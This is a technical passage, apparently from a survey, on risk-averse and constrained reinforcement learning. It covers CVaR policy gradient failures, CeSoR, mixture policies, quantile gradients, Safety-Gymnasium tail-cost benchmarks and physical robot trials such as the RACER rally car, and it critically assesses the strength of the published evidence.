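A policy gradient method represents the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network. The function assigns probability π_θ(a|s) to action a in state s. With N = 400 episodes per batch and α = 0.05, one round of training for CVaR goes as follows.

1. The agent runs 400 episodes, picking its actions at random according to these probabilities.
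2. The algorithm ranks the episodes by return. The 20th-lowest return, q̂, is its estimate of the VaR.
3. It discards the other 380 episodes.
4. In each of the 20 worst episodes, it makes the actions that the agent took less likely, in proportion to how far the return R_i fell below q̂.

The complete adjustment to θ follows the direction

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}),$$

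where ∇ log π is the change in θ that makes an action more likely. Since R_i − q̂ is never positive here, the method only ever pushes actions down. Good actions gain probability indirectly, when their alternatives lose it.

This wastes data, because 95% of the batch has no effect on the policy. At α = 0.01, only four episodes out of 400 are used. A less obvious problem is that the discarded episodes include every success, so an agent can repeatedly find an excellent strategy without learning from it. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) named this *blindness to success* in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* and built a test that exposes it.

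### The Guarded Maze

In the Guarded Maze, the agent starts somewhere in the lower left of an 8-by-8 grid. It earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard imposes a random penalty averaging 32 points. The agent observes only its own position, so it can't tell whether the guard is there.

The guard takes an average of 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points per trip, which is less than the points lost to the extra steps on the long path. The short path therefore has the higher mean return but a much worse tail. The worst 5% of short trips are the quarter of guarded trips with the highest charges. Because the charges are exponentially distributed, these average 32 × (1 + ln 4), or about 76 points. A risk-neutral policy gradient took the short path, with a mean return of 4 and a CVaR of −63.

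An agent that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.05 should take the long path. At the start of training, the agent reached the target by the long path in about 10% of episodes and by the short path in about 70%. With CVaR policy gradient, the agent soon learned to avoid the guard, and the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as half around the 15th batch. But none of these episodes entered the worst 5%, which now consisted of episodes in which the agent wandered without reaching either the guard or the target.

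Every such episode returns exactly −32, because the deductions stop there. So q̂ is also −32, each difference R_i − q̂ is zero, and the gradient vanishes. The optimizer's momentum kept moving the policy in the direction of earlier updates, but those updates had made the agent wander in the first place. By the 30th batch, about 90% of episodes ended at −32. In tests, the trained agent's mean and CVaR were both −32, still better than the risk-neutral agent's CVaR of −63.

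Greenberg and colleagues proved that an agent is very unlikely to escape from this situation by luck. Suppose that a fraction β of the policy's episodes tie for the lowest return. The gradient is zero unless fewer than αN episodes in the batch are tied. With β = 0.25, a batch of 400 contains about 100 tied episodes, and escape requires fewer than 20. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, limits the chance of this to exp(−2N(β − α)²) per batch. Until an escape happens the policy doesn't change, so the chance over n batches is at most

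$$n \, e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

For a million batches, this is about 1 in 80 million. Because N is in the exponent, larger batches make escape less likely. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy doesn't help either, since that agent has already settled on the short path. Ties of this kind can arise wherever episodes have a time limit or are scored only as pass or fail.

### CeSoR

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk), combines a gradually tightening risk level with deliberate sampling of hard conditions. The risk level starts at 1, where every episode counts, and falls linearly to the target over the first 80% of training. In the maze, with 250 updates and a target of 0.05, it is 0.525 at update 100 and 0.05 from update 200 onwards. Early in training, the tail includes nearly the whole batch, so no group of tied episodes can fill it.

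The sampler controls how often the guard appears and how much he charges on average. Each batch contains 80 episodes under the true conditions and 320 under harder ones. The algorithm calculates how often the guard was present and what he charged on average in the worst episodes, usually about a fifth of the batch, and uses these averages as the settings for the next batch. Importance weights then correct for the changed odds. If the sampler could draw episodes exactly from the tail, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall by at least a factor of 1/α, enough to offset the wasted data, but real samplers achieve only part of this reduction.

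Neither component was enough by itself. The agent still failed to learn the long path when it trained under hard conditions with a fixed risk level. When the risk level tightened but conditions were ordinary, the agent learned the short path while the level was still lenient. By the time the level was strict enough to drive it away, it had stopped trying the long path and could no longer learn it. Together, the two components work because the harsh guard makes the short path look bad while long-path episodes still contribute to learning.

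Exact importance weights would undo this effect on average, because they restore the guard's true odds. But CeSoR limits all weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, so the most expensive guards count for more than they should. This limit probably causes some of the method's early caution.

CeSoR learned to take the long path, with a mean return of 2 and a CVaR of −7. Its mean return was 2 points lower than the risk-neutral agent's, and its CVaR was 56 points higher.

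### Driving and servers

The other two benchmarks use α = 0.01. In the driving game, the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds, seeing it with a 0.7-second delay, and tries to stay close without hitting it. The lead car picks a new action 20 times per episode, each time with a 0.2% chance of braking hard, so about 4% of episodes include an emergency stop. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than that of the baselines. The CeSoR agent stayed farther back than the risk-neutral agent, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral agent had. Standard CVaR policy gradient did worse than the risk-neutral agent even on CVaR, which it was supposed to maximize.

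In the server task, an agent decides how many servers to run during an hour in which about three requests arrive per second. About once in 72 episodes, demand suddenly doubles and then subsides over several minutes, and a new server takes two minutes to start. The agent's cost includes both the servers it runs and the time that users wait. The risk-neutral agent normally ran four servers and CeSoR five, and both added more when demand jumped. The standard CVaR method ran eight servers all the time. Compared with the risk-neutral agent, CeSoR had a 44% lower CVaR cost and a 7% higher average cost. Compared with the standard method, its CVaR cost was 17% lower and its average cost 33% lower.

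In this task, the sampler could not guarantee one surge in demand per episode without also producing episodes with several. CeSoR still worked at its normal settings but failed when the share of episodes used to update the sampler rose from 20% to 30%.

These improvements are large, but the published confidence intervals measure variation between episodes, not between training runs, so they don't show how often a new run would succeed. CeSoR's convergence proof also assumes continuous returns, which excludes the tied returns that cause blindness in the maze.

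CeSoR's main practical limitation is that it needs some control over the training conditions. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that engineers could collect driving data at more dangerous hours of the day. But engineers can't control how often a child runs into a real road, so for most serious dangers the method needs a simulator.

### Mixture policies

Many tasks require special caution only in a few situations. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, build this into the policy:

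$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + (1 - w(s))\,\pi^{n}(a \mid s).$$

The risk-neutral part πⁿ learns from every stored episode, including successful ones. CVaR policy gradient trains only the adjustable part π′ and the weight w, which determines how often the agent uses π′ in each state.

Luo and colleagues tested the idea in a smaller maze, where the shortest path crosses a square whose reward has a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1 and with 50 episodes per batch, the standard method's gradient was zero most of the time. The mixture learned to take the detour, and it relied on π′ mainly near the start, where the two routes separate. But they had given it the optimal risk-neutral policy in advance, so it could already reach the goal.

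A harder task was to land a simulated spacecraft where touching down on the right half of the ground adds random noise to the reward. Here the mixture had to learn its risk-neutral part during training. It received about as much reward as a risk-neutral agent and landed on the left more often. Supplying a pretrained risk-neutral network made the mixture less cautious, possibly because that network had been trained on few of the states along the safer route.

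Luo and colleagues also ran CeSoR's published code on the driving game, with α = 0.05, 80 episodes per batch and ten training runs. Both CeSoR and the mixture beat the standard method on the mean and on CVaR, with CeSoR slightly ahead. This is better evidence for CeSoR than the original driving result, because it includes variation between runs. The mixture doesn't need control over the leading car, so it is easier to use outside a simulator, but it helps less in tasks that require caution throughout.

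### Return capping and quantile gradients

Harry Mead and colleagues proposed *return capping* in 2025. It follows from the threshold formula for CVaR, in which any return above the threshold b counts the same as b. The algorithm therefore replaces each return R with min(R, b) and maximizes the mean of these capped returns. It can also divide the capped return into rewards for each step, so every episode contributes to learning.

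For the delivery robot with two jobs left, the correct cap at α = 0.5 is 9. Without a tip, the gamble on 12 or nothing is worth 9 or 0 after capping, an average of 4.5, so it beats the regular job's certain 4. After a tip of 5, only 4 more points count, so the gamble is worth 2 on average and the certain 4 is better. These choices maximize CVaR. However, the correct cap is the VaR of the best policy, which nobody knows before finding that policy.

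*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) instead uses the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. It splits the objective between two expressions for CVaR, one that produces the usual CVaR gradient and one that produces a gradient for VaR. VaR has its own Bellman equation, so the agent can learn from every step of every episode. A network predicts the quantiles of the remaining return, and training makes an action more likely if it reduces the chance that the return ends below the relevant quantile.

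They compared the methods over ten training runs on each task, with α = 0.1 in the maze and 0.2 in the other tasks. In the pendulum task, the agent balances a pole on a cart and should keep away from a region with noisy rewards.

| | Maze | Spacecraft landing | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | No useful policy | Slow to learn | Cautious but slow |
| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than CVaR policy gradient | Faster than CVaR policy gradient |
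| Return capping | High return, long path in only some runs | High return, not reliably on the quiet side | High return, often in the noisy region |
| Quantile gradients | Long path, learned quickly | Nearly always on the quiet side | High return, away from the noise |

Quantile gradients did best in all three tasks, and return capping fell short in the maze even though Luo and Delage could give it the correct cap there. However, the comparison disadvantages CVaR policy gradient, because with 20 episodes per batch it learned from only two episodes at a time in the maze and four in the other tasks. Nobody has proved that the new component of quantile gradients converges from an arbitrary starting policy, but Luo and Delage can fade it out during training, which leaves the guarantees of the original method.

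The policies in this comparison choose actions from the current state alone, without using the rewards already received. As with the robot's two jobs, this can prevent them from achieving the best CVaR, however fast they learn.

### Reward redistribution

The budget method of Bäuerle and Ott avoids the ceiling by adding the amount b that the agent still has to earn to its state. But it gives no reward until the end of the episode, so the agent gets little guidance along the way. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread the same information over the steps. When the agent receives a reward r, it is credited with

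$$\tilde r = b^+ - (b - r)^+,$$

the amount by which that step reduced the remaining shortfall. Without discounting, these credits are the same as the step-by-step payments in return capping. What differs is that the agent knows its remaining budget and learns what to do for every starting budget, so nobody has to guess the cap beforehand.

The change also fixes a problem in tasks that never end. In these tasks, the final reward never arrives, and an algorithm that starts from bounded estimates can converge to a value of zero for every state. Muni and colleagues proved that the correct solution is the only bounded one in their version, and that each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

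The method uses data efficiently because, once the agent observes a reward, the next budget can be calculated from any current budget with simple arithmetic. A single step can therefore update the estimates for all budgets. In a small grid world, the agent received a penalty of 1 for each move and 10 for each crater. The algorithm tracked 5,000 budget levels and converged after about 50,000 training iterations. One run produced policies for every α from 0.01 to 1. As α fell, the agent switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. The switch came between α = 0.5 and 0.6, where results also varied most among the ten runs.

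Rounding the budget to a grid with spacing Δ reduces CVaR by at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α). With γ = 0.9, penalties of up to 10 and 5,000 grid points, the worst possible return is −100, and this bound is 0.36 at α = 1 but 36 at α = 0.01. The guarantee is therefore weak for rare failures, although the actual error may be much smaller. Muni and colleagues have tested the method only with tables, and the guarantees would not hold with a neural network.

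### Distributional critics

A *distributional critic* is a learned model that predicts the distribution of future returns instead of only their mean. A common version outputs a list of quantiles for each action; Luo and colleagues used 80. After each step, the algorithm compares these quantiles with a sampled outcome, which is the reward just received plus a prediction for the next state. The predicted 10% quantile rises slightly if the outcome lies above it and falls nine times as far if the outcome lies below it. These movements balance when 10% of outcomes lie below the prediction. To estimate CVaR at α = 0.1, the agent averages the lowest tenth of the quantiles.

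Greenberg and colleagues argue that such a critic still has both faults of CVaR policy gradient, even though it learns from every episode. Only the lowest quantiles guide the agent's choices, and ordinary outcomes barely change them. The predictions also depend on the agent's later actions. While the agent still acts at random, the worst 5% of outcomes may be timeouts whichever action it takes first, so all actions look equally bad.

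In the Guarded Maze, a risk-neutral agent with a distributional critic had a mean of 3 and a CVaR of −73. Using CVaR to pick actions only after training gave a mean of −32 and a CVaR of −39. An agent that used CVaR throughout training had a mean and CVaR of −32, as did CVaR policy gradient.

Luo and colleagues also got poor results from distributional critics. In the landing task, two versions failed to learn a reasonable policy at α = 0.1 within two million steps. They blame a mismatch in objectives caused by applying the same α afresh in every state. This mismatch is a real flaw, but it probably doesn't explain the failure in the Guarded Maze, where continuing along the long path is better than wandering at every point on the way.

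Distributional critics work in some tasks, such as Moghimi and Ku's trading simulation, where returns vary smoothly and are rarely equal. In their landing task, weighting the mean and CVaR equally raised CVaR from −13.5 to −2.9 and the mean from 22.3 to 31.7. The weight on the mean lets successful episodes influence the policy, somewhat as CeSoR's gradual schedule does. But the new CVaR had a standard deviation of about 21 across training runs, so the gain in CVaR may be due to chance.

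### Tests with known dangers

Designed worlds make it easier to find faults in training methods. The long path is clearly right, so an agent that ends up wandering has failed, and researchers can remove one component at a time to find out why. They can also run many tests. Muni and colleagues ran each policy 10,000 times, so the worst 1% contained 100 episodes, far more than a trial on real streets could usually supply.

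These experiments are less informative about whether CVaR is the right thing to maximize. In the tasks of Luo and colleagues and of Luo and Delage, the danger is symmetric noise added to the reward, so an agent that only penalized variance would avoid the same squares and landing zones. The Guarded Maze is closer to a real hazard because the guard only takes points away.

Even in a simulated environment, it can be unclear which behavior is correctly risk-averse. One of the main results for mixture policies came from two simulated walking robots that learned to move away from a noisy region, while robots trained with the standard method stayed near their starting point. Luo and Delage excluded both robots from their own tests because policies could earn high returns while wandering near the start, which made it hard to tell what counted as cautious behavior. They describe designing meaningful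 risk-averse tasks as a research problem in itself.

In all of these experiments, the agent also faces the same dangers in testing that the designers specified for training. CeSoR has a further advantage in the maze, because its sampler directly controls the two numbers that make the short path dangerous. A real robot's engineers may not know which numbers those are. The policy CeSoR learned in the maze would still do well if the guard's penalty doubled, because it takes the long path and never meets him. But if he moved to the long path, the agent would walk into him every time, since it observes only its own position and has learned a single route.

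## Benchmark tests of agents trained under safety limits

Most constrained reinforcement learning methods limit only the average cost per episode. Researchers usually test these methods in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, and report the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming also measured the worst 10% of episodes in three navigation tasks and found that their average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Some newer methods seem to do much better on one of the same tasks, but their tests measured safety differently.

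### How a multiplier enforces a budget

Many of these methods turn the limit into a penalty. With a budget d and a weight λ, called the *multiplier*, training looks for

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; E[R^\pi] - \lambda\,(E[C^\pi] - d).$$

The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, measures the average cost C̄ of recent episodes and then adjusts the multiplier, with a small step size η:

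$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar C - d)\big)$$

If the limit on average safety cost is 25 and recent episodes average 30, the Lagrange multiplier rises by 5η, where η is its step size. The increase is the same whether every episode had a cost of 30 or one in twenty had a cost of 600 and the rest had none. When the average falls below 25, the multiplier shrinks and can reach zero. While it is zero, the agent trains on reward alone, however high the costs of its worst episodes.

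A multiplier of zero can also switch off extra safeguards. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) penalizes actions whose cost is uncertain, meaning that several separately trained critics disagree about it. The multiplier also scales this penalty, and in one of the paper's tasks the multiplier was above zero in only 0.1% of the logged updates.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that the agent may break the limit while the multiplier λ is too small and learn too slowly if λ starts too large. The multiplier also reacts late, so costs tend to overshoot the budget and oscillate around it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduces both problems by making the multiplier respond to the current overrun and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement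 Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the oscillation further with a controller that includes the earlier ones as special cases. Both methods keep the mean closer to the budget, but they still treat the two policies with a mean of 30 alike.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead searches at each update for the small policy change that most improves return while keeping the predicted average cost within a limit. This limit also applies only to the mean.

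### Five standard algorithms

In PointGoal1, a small robot drives to a series of goals on a plane with eight randomly placed hazard zones. PointGoal2 is a harder version. In PointButton1, the robot has to press the correct button while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. Each step in a hazard adds 1 to the cost, as do other violations such as pressing a wrong button. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

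Tetteh and Fleming set a budget of 25 and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. Three of the algorithms combine a multiplier with a standard learning method (SAC, TRPO or PPO). The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the cost limit into each policy update. Tail cost in the table is the average cost of the ten most costly episodes.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost |
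|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
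| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

CPO on PointGoal1 is the only entry that is safe on average but unsafe in its worst episodes. Its ten worst episodes account for nearly three quarters of its total cost, while the other 90 have a cost of about 6 each. It also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9.

The other eight entries exceed the budget even on average. For SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, the 90 episodes with the lowest cost still averaged about 40. These algorithms failed to meet the mean constraint, so their large tails are weak evidence about whether meeting it is enough.

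Hou and colleagues made a rough count of how often a trained policy meets its cost budget on average but exceeds it in the worst 5% of test episodes. They trained seven methods on five tasks, with five runs each, using an artificial cost that occasionally jumps. Of the 175 final policies, 18 showed this pattern, and most combinations of method and task had no such policies. They tested each policy on only 20 episodes, so the worst 5% was a single episode, and they probably missed some cases.

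### Four stronger constraints

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of constraint that respond to more than average cost.

- *Feasibility gating* predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation, and pursues reward only in states where it can.
- *Budget as state* adds the unspent fraction of the budget to what the agent observes, and replaces reward with a penalty once the budget is gone.
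- A *tail-driven multiplier* adjusts λ according to the tail of the last ten training episodes instead of their mean.
- A *quantile critic*, which is a distributional critic for cost, penalizes each action by the average of its highest predicted costs.

Of the 38 training runs, 29 were on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1. None of the 17 PointGoal1 policies that went through the standard test had a safe tail cost. As the penalties grew stronger, return fell towards zero, but tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. The two kinds of constraint also tested on PointButton1 did no better there, with returns near zero and tail costs between 200 and 420.

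A robot that has stopped pursuing its task could park somewhere harmless, so it is surprising that these robots still run up such costs. More likely, they never learned to drive well enough to leave a hazard, since excessive caution doesn't explain the costs. Some of the failures may also be bad luck, because each configuration had only one training run.

### Legged robots with a speed limit

The results were very different in four locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends above a speed limit. For these tests, Tetteh and Fleming built OQ-SAC, which combines a quantile critic with optimistic exploration. During training, it shifts the robot's actions towards those that could plausibly bring high reward at low cost. The multiplier is fixed at a value chosen for each task.

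OQ-SAC kept the tail cost within budget in every run on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, Walker2d, it did so in four of five runs, and the remaining run had a tail cost of 28.3. Simpler versions were also tested on two of the tasks.

| | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah tail cost | Hopper return | Hopper tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC with a mean-cost penalty | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
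| OQ-SAC without optimistic exploration | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, lower cost target (one run) | 1,693 | 25 or less | 1,000 | 25 or less |

The version that penalizes only mean cost did as well as the full method, although their returns on HalfCheetah are not directly comparable because the full method trained for half as long there. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian also kept tail costs safe on Ant and Walker2d with an average-cost target of 25, and did so on HalfCheetah and Hopper when the target was lowered to 10 and 5, respectively.

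The size of the penalty probably explains much of this. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC applies a penalty of 25 for each step above the speed limit, while the robot receives a reward of about 3 per step, so speeding isn't worthwhile under any risk measure. If an agent can avoid the penalty altogether, its mean and tail are both zero, so the choice between them hardly matters.

None of these results held on the navigation tasks. On PointGoal2, PointButton1 and two similar tasks, OQ-SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian had average returns of at most 7 and tail costs from 76 to 475.

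### When a tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control its tail risk when episodes that are both safe and productive are frequent. They ran one OQ-SAC policy on each task for 200 episodes. All episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d stayed within budget, and the typical return of these safe episodes was above 2,900. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

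This explanation fits the results, but it is partly true by definition. If ten of 100 episodes each have a cost above 25, the average of the worst ten is above 25. Any policy that passes must therefore stay within budget in at least 91 episodes, and if it also has a high return, most of those episodes will usually be productive. The explanation would be more useful if researchers could use it to predict which tasks are controllable before training an agent, for instance by checking whether a hand-written controller can reach the goals safely.

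The severity of the original tail is a poor guide to whether other methods can eliminate it. With SAC-Lagrangian, 85 of 200 HalfCheetah episodes exceeded ten times the budget, compared with 6 of 200 on PointButton1. Yet HalfCheetah was the task where other methods brought the tail to zero.

Tetteh and Fleming came closest to testing their explanation when they varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and trained OQ-SAC once for each number.

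| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With one, four and eight hazards, the robot earned about the same return while safe episodes became rarer and the tail grew, as expected from the explanation. The run with two hazards did not fit this pattern. It had the largest share of safe episodes, but its six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce that tail. The robot also earned no return, so this training run probably failed.

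The tail was unsafe in every setting, even the one with a single hazard. This doesn't prove that the tail couldn't be controlled, because the penalty was light. Each step in a hazard reduced the robot's reward by 0.06, about twice its average reward per step, while the penalty on HalfCheetah was nearly nine times the average reward per step. A heavier penalty might have made the tail safe when there was only one hazard.

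The evidence has other weaknesses, most of which Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge. Most results come from three training runs, with each run's tail estimated from ten episodes. The tail was controlled in every locomotion task and in no navigation task, so any difference between the two kinds of task could explain the result. For example, a legged robot can always slow down, whereas a wheeled robot has to find a way around each hazard.

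### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that navigation robots can stay within the same budget of 25. Their method, EVO, is CPO with a safety margin:

$$E[C^\pi] + q \le d$$

EVO sets the margin q by collecting the episodes that cost more than average, fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the excess, and taking a high quantile of that distribution. If q is 8 and the budget is 25, the average cost must stay below 17. In effect, EVO lowers the cost target by an amount that depends on the observed tail. It also replays unusually costly or rewarding experiences more often, and reuses reweighted data from earlier policies to make the fit more stable.

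EVO's statistical basis is weaker than its name suggests. Extreme value theory describes values above a high threshold, but EVO sets the threshold at the mean and fits the distribution to small samples (20 in the main experiments). Gao and colleagues show that the fitted curves match their training data better than normal distributions do. They also prove that a large enough margin keeps the cost within budget after an update, but only in expectation.

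EVO was trained on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with six runs each. Its average cost quickly fell below the budget of 25 and stayed there, which the EVO paper describes as zero constraint violations. But a curve of average costs can't show whether individual episodes exceeded the budget. The paper also divides average return by the share of episodes over budget and rescales the result, which gives EVO 0.275 and CPO 0.175 on PointGoal1. Readers can't recover the return or the violation rate from this score, and it doesn't reflect how far over budget the episodes went.

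### SteinGate

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with a switch. The method takes a batch of recent episodes, 16 in the goal tasks, and divides each episode's cost by the budget, capping the result at 1. It then compares these values with a reference distribution of acceptable costs, which specifies how many episodes should have zero cost, how many may exceed the budget and how the rest should be spread in between.

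The comparison uses the Stein discrepancy, which needs only sampled costs from the current policy and no formula for their distribution. Adding a multiple of the discrepancy to the reference's risk gives an upper bound on the policy's risk. If the bound is below a threshold, the next update optimizes for reward; otherwise it only reduces cost. Chemingui and colleagues prove that risk stays below the threshold with high probability if updates are small and the multiple is large enough. Because of sampling error, this guarantee provides little assurance about very rare failures. If 1.3% of episodes go over budget, about 81% of 16-episode batches contain no such episode.

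For the last fifth of training, the next table shows the share of episodes that stayed within budget and, after the slash, the average return of those episodes. In PointCircle1, the robot drives around a circle without leaving a marked area. CarGoal1 is PointGoal1 with a vehicle that is harder to steer. Sauté is the original budget-as-state method.

| | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointCircle1 |
|---|---|---|---|
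| CPO | 25.8% / 19.2 | 25.7% / 22.9 | 77.5% / 47.2 |
| Sauté | 56.3% / 14.3 | 57.5% / 17.5 | 99.2% / 41.3 |
| EVO | 98.8% / 3.7 | 99.7% / 3.2 | 99.0% / 44.3 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% / 9.8 | 99.8% / 12.7 | 99.2% / 46.2 |

In the goal tasks, SteinGate stayed within budget almost every time but earned only about half of CPO's return. In PointCircle1, its return was almost as high as CPO's, which suggests that the layout of the hazards affects this tradeoff more than whether a robot drives or walks.

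The comparison may be unfair to EVO. Its published code leaves several settings undocumented, and Chemingui and colleagues had to choose them after a limited search. They found that EVO earned much less reward than Sauté on PointGoal1, while Gao and colleagues found that it earned more.

### Whether the tests are comparable

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that OQ-SAC adapts and did measure the tail after training. All four groups tested on PointGoal1, but under different conditions.

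| | Training steps | Runs per method | Budget / episode length | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and Fleming | 1 million | 1 to 4 | 25 / 1,000 steps | Average cost of the worst 10%, after training |
| McCarthy and colleagues | 5 million | 10 | 10 / 400 steps | Average cost of the worst 50% and 25%, after training |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million | 6 | 25 / 1,000 steps | Average cost and violation rate, during training |
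| Chemingui and colleagues | 10 million | 6 | 25 / 1,000 steps | Share of episodes within budget, late in training |

Tetteh and Fleming's robots had only a tenth to a fifth as much training as those in the other three studies, so some of the behavior that looked uncontrollable may have been due to undertraining. Results for the same method also vary widely between studies. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that at least 99% of its Car Goal episodes during training incurred no safety penalties, while Chemingui and colleagues found that only 57.5% of Sauté's CarGoal1 episodes stayed within the safety limit. The returns were about 3 in the older test and 17.5 in the newer one, so the two tasks probably differed.

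McCarthy and colleagues provide the best evidence that training agents to be careful need not drastically reduce their return in navigation tasks. On PointGoal1, an agent trained with an ordinary mean constraint earned a return of 35.1, and the average cost of its worst 25% of episodes was 31.0. Their method lowered this tail cost to 10.0, equal to the budget, with a return of 32.8. However, the tail cost had a standard deviation of 2.9 across training runs, so some runs must have been over budget. On PointButton1, the tail cost averaged 12.7. They did not report the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which would be at least as high.

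SteinGate's tail cost is also unknown, because its results count an episode that costs 26 the same as one that costs 900. If 1.3% of episodes go over budget, they make up 13% of the worst tenth. If the rest of that tenth costs 15 on average, the average for the whole tenth stays within 25 as long as the over-budget episodes average less than about 92. In Tetteh and Fleming's PointGoal1 tests, the worst 10% of episodes averaged more than 92 for all five standard algorithms. The SteinGate code is public, so anyone could measure the tail cost by running 100 test episodes with each trained policy and reporting the cost of each episode.

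## Trials on physical robots

Hardware trials usually number in the tens or hundreds, because someone has to pick up a physical robot when it falls and perhaps repair it, whereas a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage. By the rule of three, even 150 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 2% at the 95% confidence level, and most studies run far fewer trials than that.

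Hardware trials can measure safety during learning or after deployment. The rally car and robot arm described below learned on physical hardware, and researchers counted their accidents during training. The walking robots learned in simulation, so their hardware trials tested finished policies. Caution clearly reduced accidents while the arm was learning, but it helped the walking robots only on some terrain.

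### A rally car that learns on the track

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive around an outdoor figure-eight course. The car was rewarded for its speed towards the next checkpoint and learned from scratch in about 20 minutes of driving. A person had to reset it after a serious crash or a rollover.

The car uses several distributional critics, which start from different random weights and learn from the same drives. Their predictions agree in situations the car has often encountered and tend to diverge in unfamiliar ones. RACER pools the predicted distributions and trains the policy to choose actions for which the pooled distribution has a high CVaR.

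Suppose four of five critics predict a guaranteed return of 10 for a fast turn. The fifth predicts a 50% chance of a rollover, which returns 0, and a 50% chance of 10. Pooling the five predictions gives a 10% chance of 0, so the mean is still 9, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0. Averaging the five separate CVaRs would give 8. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the CVaR of the pool never exceeds the average of the separate CVaRs, so disagreement among the critics can lower an action's score but never raise it. The car therefore avoids unfamiliar situations as well as those the critics predict to be dangerous.

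This protection fails if all the critics are wrong in the same way. To make that less likely, training also pushes their predictions apart for speeds above the car's current limit, where there is little data.

The speed limit starts low. The policy can output any speed, but a smooth function maps that output into the permitted range. Training raises the limit when doing so would increase the pool's CVaR. As the car collects data near the limit, the predictions there become more certain, and the limit can rise again. The method needs some actions that are safe from the start, such as driving slowly, and Stachowicz and Levine note that not every task has them.

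They compared RACER with an earlier system based on SAC, a standard risk-neutral algorithm.

| | Crashes in training | Crashes above 2 m/s | Final lap time | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4 | 2 | 5.9 s | 2.92 m/s |
| RACER | 2 | 0 | 5.2 s | 3.32 m/s |

Stachowicz and Levine claim in their introduction that RACER cut failures by more than half, but the real car's crashes fell from four to two, which is exactly half. They do not state how many times they trained each system, and they show one learning curve for each. If both systems were equally likely to crash, six crashes would split at least as unevenly as four to two about 69% of the time, so the real-car results provide almost no evidence that RACER crashes less.

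The absence of high-speed crashes is also weak evidence. Even at its final pace, the car could complete only about 230 laps in 20 minutes, and having no high-speed crashes in that many laps is compatible with a rate of one every 77 laps. The crashes that did occur all happened during learning, and the results for the finished policy cover only its speed.

### Whether caution made the car faster

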